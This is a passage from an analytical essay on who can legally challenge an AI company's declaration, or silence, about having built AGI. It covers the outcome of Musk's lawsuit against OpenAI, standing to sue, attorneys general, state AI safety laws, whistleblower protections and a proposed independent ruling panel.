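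After a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that this defeated both claims against OpenAI, so the jury didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a trust. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

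Fortune (2026) describes the time limit as three years. The news site devtake gives cut-off dates including 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, three and two years before Musk filed the federal case, so the limit was probably shorter for one claim. The evidence that Musk knew early was strong. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But a claim that GPT-4 was AGI would have been within the limit, because OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

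Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He is right that the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had unlawfully enriched themselves. But the judge said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot". She also thought an appeal would be difficult because the date was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. No appeal ruling has been reported. If Musk won, the next decision would concern the donations, not AGI.

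Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft that the judge had set aside for later. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July the judge issued an order that could lead to a hearing on the claims, though she had been sceptical of them.

### Who else could sue

Different people could challenge different parts of a company's conduct, and few of them could ask directly whether it has built AGI.

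| Who | What they could contest | What evidence they could get |
|---|---|---|
| Contract partner | A finding that ends its rights or makes it pay | Any reports the contract promises, and internal documents once it sues |
| Donor | Use of a gift against its stated purpose | Internal documents, if a judge accepts that the gift may have had conditions |
| State attorney general | A nonprofit's departure from its mission, or a breach of terms agreed with the state | Documents on demand, even before a lawsuit |
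| Shareholder | False statements to investors, or directors who neglect the company's public mission | Some company records, if the shareholder has a proper purpose |
| Rival | False advertising, or agreements that restrict competition | Internal documents relevant to those claims |
| Member of the public | Very little without a personal loss | Public test results and press reports |

A contract partner has the clearest right to sue, but it will use that right only when a finding hurts its own interests, as was the case for Microsoft under its old clause.

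OpenAI's shareholders may soon find it easier to sue. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over its public mission only if they together hold at least 2 percent of its shares, which is about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Thousands of investors and any competitor could afford that. They would still have to show that the directors had failed to balance the mission against profit, and courts usually defer to directors who have no personal stake in a decision.

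Members of the public are in the weakest position, even though OpenAI's charter promises them the benefits of AGI. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury, and a person who never received a benefit from AGI would struggle to show what it was worth. Customers can at least point to money they paid. ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the users' claims to private arbitration.

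In the cut-off model, wider standing to sue raises the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose a finding of AGI would impose new duties on a company, a loss of 5, and bring it no gain, and the expected penalty for a false declaration is 1. If the penalty for wrongful silence is 40 and the chance of a successful challenge is one in 50, the expected penalty for silence is 0.8 and the company never declares. If more people can sue and the chance rises to one in five, the expected penalty rises to 8 and the company declares once it is 67 percent sure that it has AGI.

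### Attorneys general and state laws

An attorney general doesn't need to have suffered a loss to sue. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) explains that Delaware and California, like most states, give their attorneys general authority over nonprofits that are formed or do business there. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both attorneys general have authority over it.

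The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's reorganisation go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments, including that directors put the mission first on safety and security. Under Delaware's terms, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors did not sit on the company's board.

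An attorney general can easily check who sits on a board, but the terms are much less help in a dispute over AGI because they cover control and safety, not when AGI has arrived. The state would have to argue that a false finding, or a refusal to make any finding, departed from the mission. Without internal messages showing a financial motive, a court would probably hesitate to overrule directors on a question that divides experts.

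Some state laws also punish false statements about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

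"We have not built AGI" is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk, so a company could say it falsely without breaking the California law. A false claim that a model couldn't carry out a major cyberattack could break the law, but the $1 million fine is tiny compared with the $85 billion that OpenAI could lose, in the earlier example, by keeping its promise to assist a rival. The law's main value for AGI disputes may be the safety reports it requires, which other challengers could use as evidence.

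Employees often have the best evidence that a company's finding about AGI is false. California's law protects staff whose work involves assessing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But an employee who knows only that the company has built AGI and is hiding it from a partner might not qualify, because breaking a contract isn't in itself a danger to public safety. The law also doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR among those to whom staff may report. A company that pledges to take on duties at AGI could promise not to punish staff who tell a named outside panel that those duties now apply.

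Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act. In California, the attorney general may also grant a private person "relator" status, which allows that person to bring a state-supervised case about a charity. A group of researchers could use this route to challenge a nonprofit's silence about AGI, and the state could turn away applicants who mainly wanted to damage a competitor.

### Rivals as challengers

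A rival AI company knows which tests are easy to pass and which claims to doubt. It has good reason to look for mistakes and can afford years of litigation. It can also challenge a premature declaration of AGI in court, because American law lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising costs it sales. "We have built AGI" might be too vague to count as a false statement, but a false claim that a system outperforms accountants would be easier to disprove. A rival can't use this law against a company that stays silent about having built AGI, because that company hasn't advertised anything.

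Musk's case shows how much a determined opponent can make public. The trial revealed the 2019 contract's definition of AGI. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman worried about telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to staying a nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) In a 2018 email, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The case ended on the time limit for suing, so the jury never decided whether anyone had misled Musk. But investors, journalists and attorneys general can now read evidence that they would probably never have obtained themselves.

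The drawbacks are just as clear. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "pretending to represent the public" while trying to slow down a competitor. It listed press attacks, a "pretextual demand for corporate records" and what it called a sham bid of $97.4 billion for its assets. According to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*, the judge allowed the harassment claims to go forward. This means the claims were legally sufficient, but the judge had not decided whether they were true.

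In June 2026 a judge dismissed another suit by Musk's side, in which xAI claimed that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI did so (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). It was the second dismissal, and OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). An award of that size would not discourage a company with billions to spend.

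Secrecy would be a bigger problem in a case about AGI than it was in Musk's. To prove that OpenAI had built AGI, a rival would need evidence about OpenAI's best unreleased systems, which is what a competitor would most like to see. Judges can restrict such evidence to outside lawyers and experts, but those experts often work for several AI companies and can't forget what they have read. Judges can also refuse requests that are too broad. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that a Texas court refused to let OpenAI see a confidential settlement between Musk's company and Apple because it wasn't relevant to the case.

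Rivals should therefore be able to raise the question of whether a company has built AGI, but they shouldn't control the case or see all the evidence. Excluding rivals entirely would leave it to the attorneys general to act when a company fails to declare AGI, and they have many other duties and few AI specialists.

### A right to ask for a ruling

A contract or pledge could give outsiders a narrower right than the right to sue. Anyone who trades credit default swaps on the standard terms can ask a committee to rule on a default, and an AGI pledge could let rivals, researchers or the OpenAI Foundation ask an outside panel whether AGI exists. The person asking would submit public evidence, such as test results, and the panel would examine the company's systems and publish a reasoned answer. A rival would win no damages and see no secrets, so it would have much less to gain from a weak request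 than from a weak lawsuit.

A rival could still gain from the distraction a request causes, and a deposit would help prevent that. Suppose a rival would gain $2 million by tying up a competitor's staff, but must pay a $5 million deposit that it loses if the panel finds no reasonable basis for the request. A weak request with an 80 percent chance of losing the deposit would cost the rival $4 million on average, more than it would gain. A serious request with a 10 percent chance would cost $0.5 million on average. Few university researchers could risk even that, so the panel should waive the deposit for people with no financial interest in the answer.

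The company would have to agree to this in advance. Few companies volunteer for more scrutiny, but a partner, a large donor or an attorney general could demand it as a condition of a deal. The agreement should make the panel's answer binding, because otherwise the company could ignore an unwelcome ruling. It should also set its own time limit for outsiders to request a ruling, starting only when the company publishes a finding or the hidden evidence comes to light. If outsiders had three years from the day the company reached AGI, the company could keep quiet until their time ran out.
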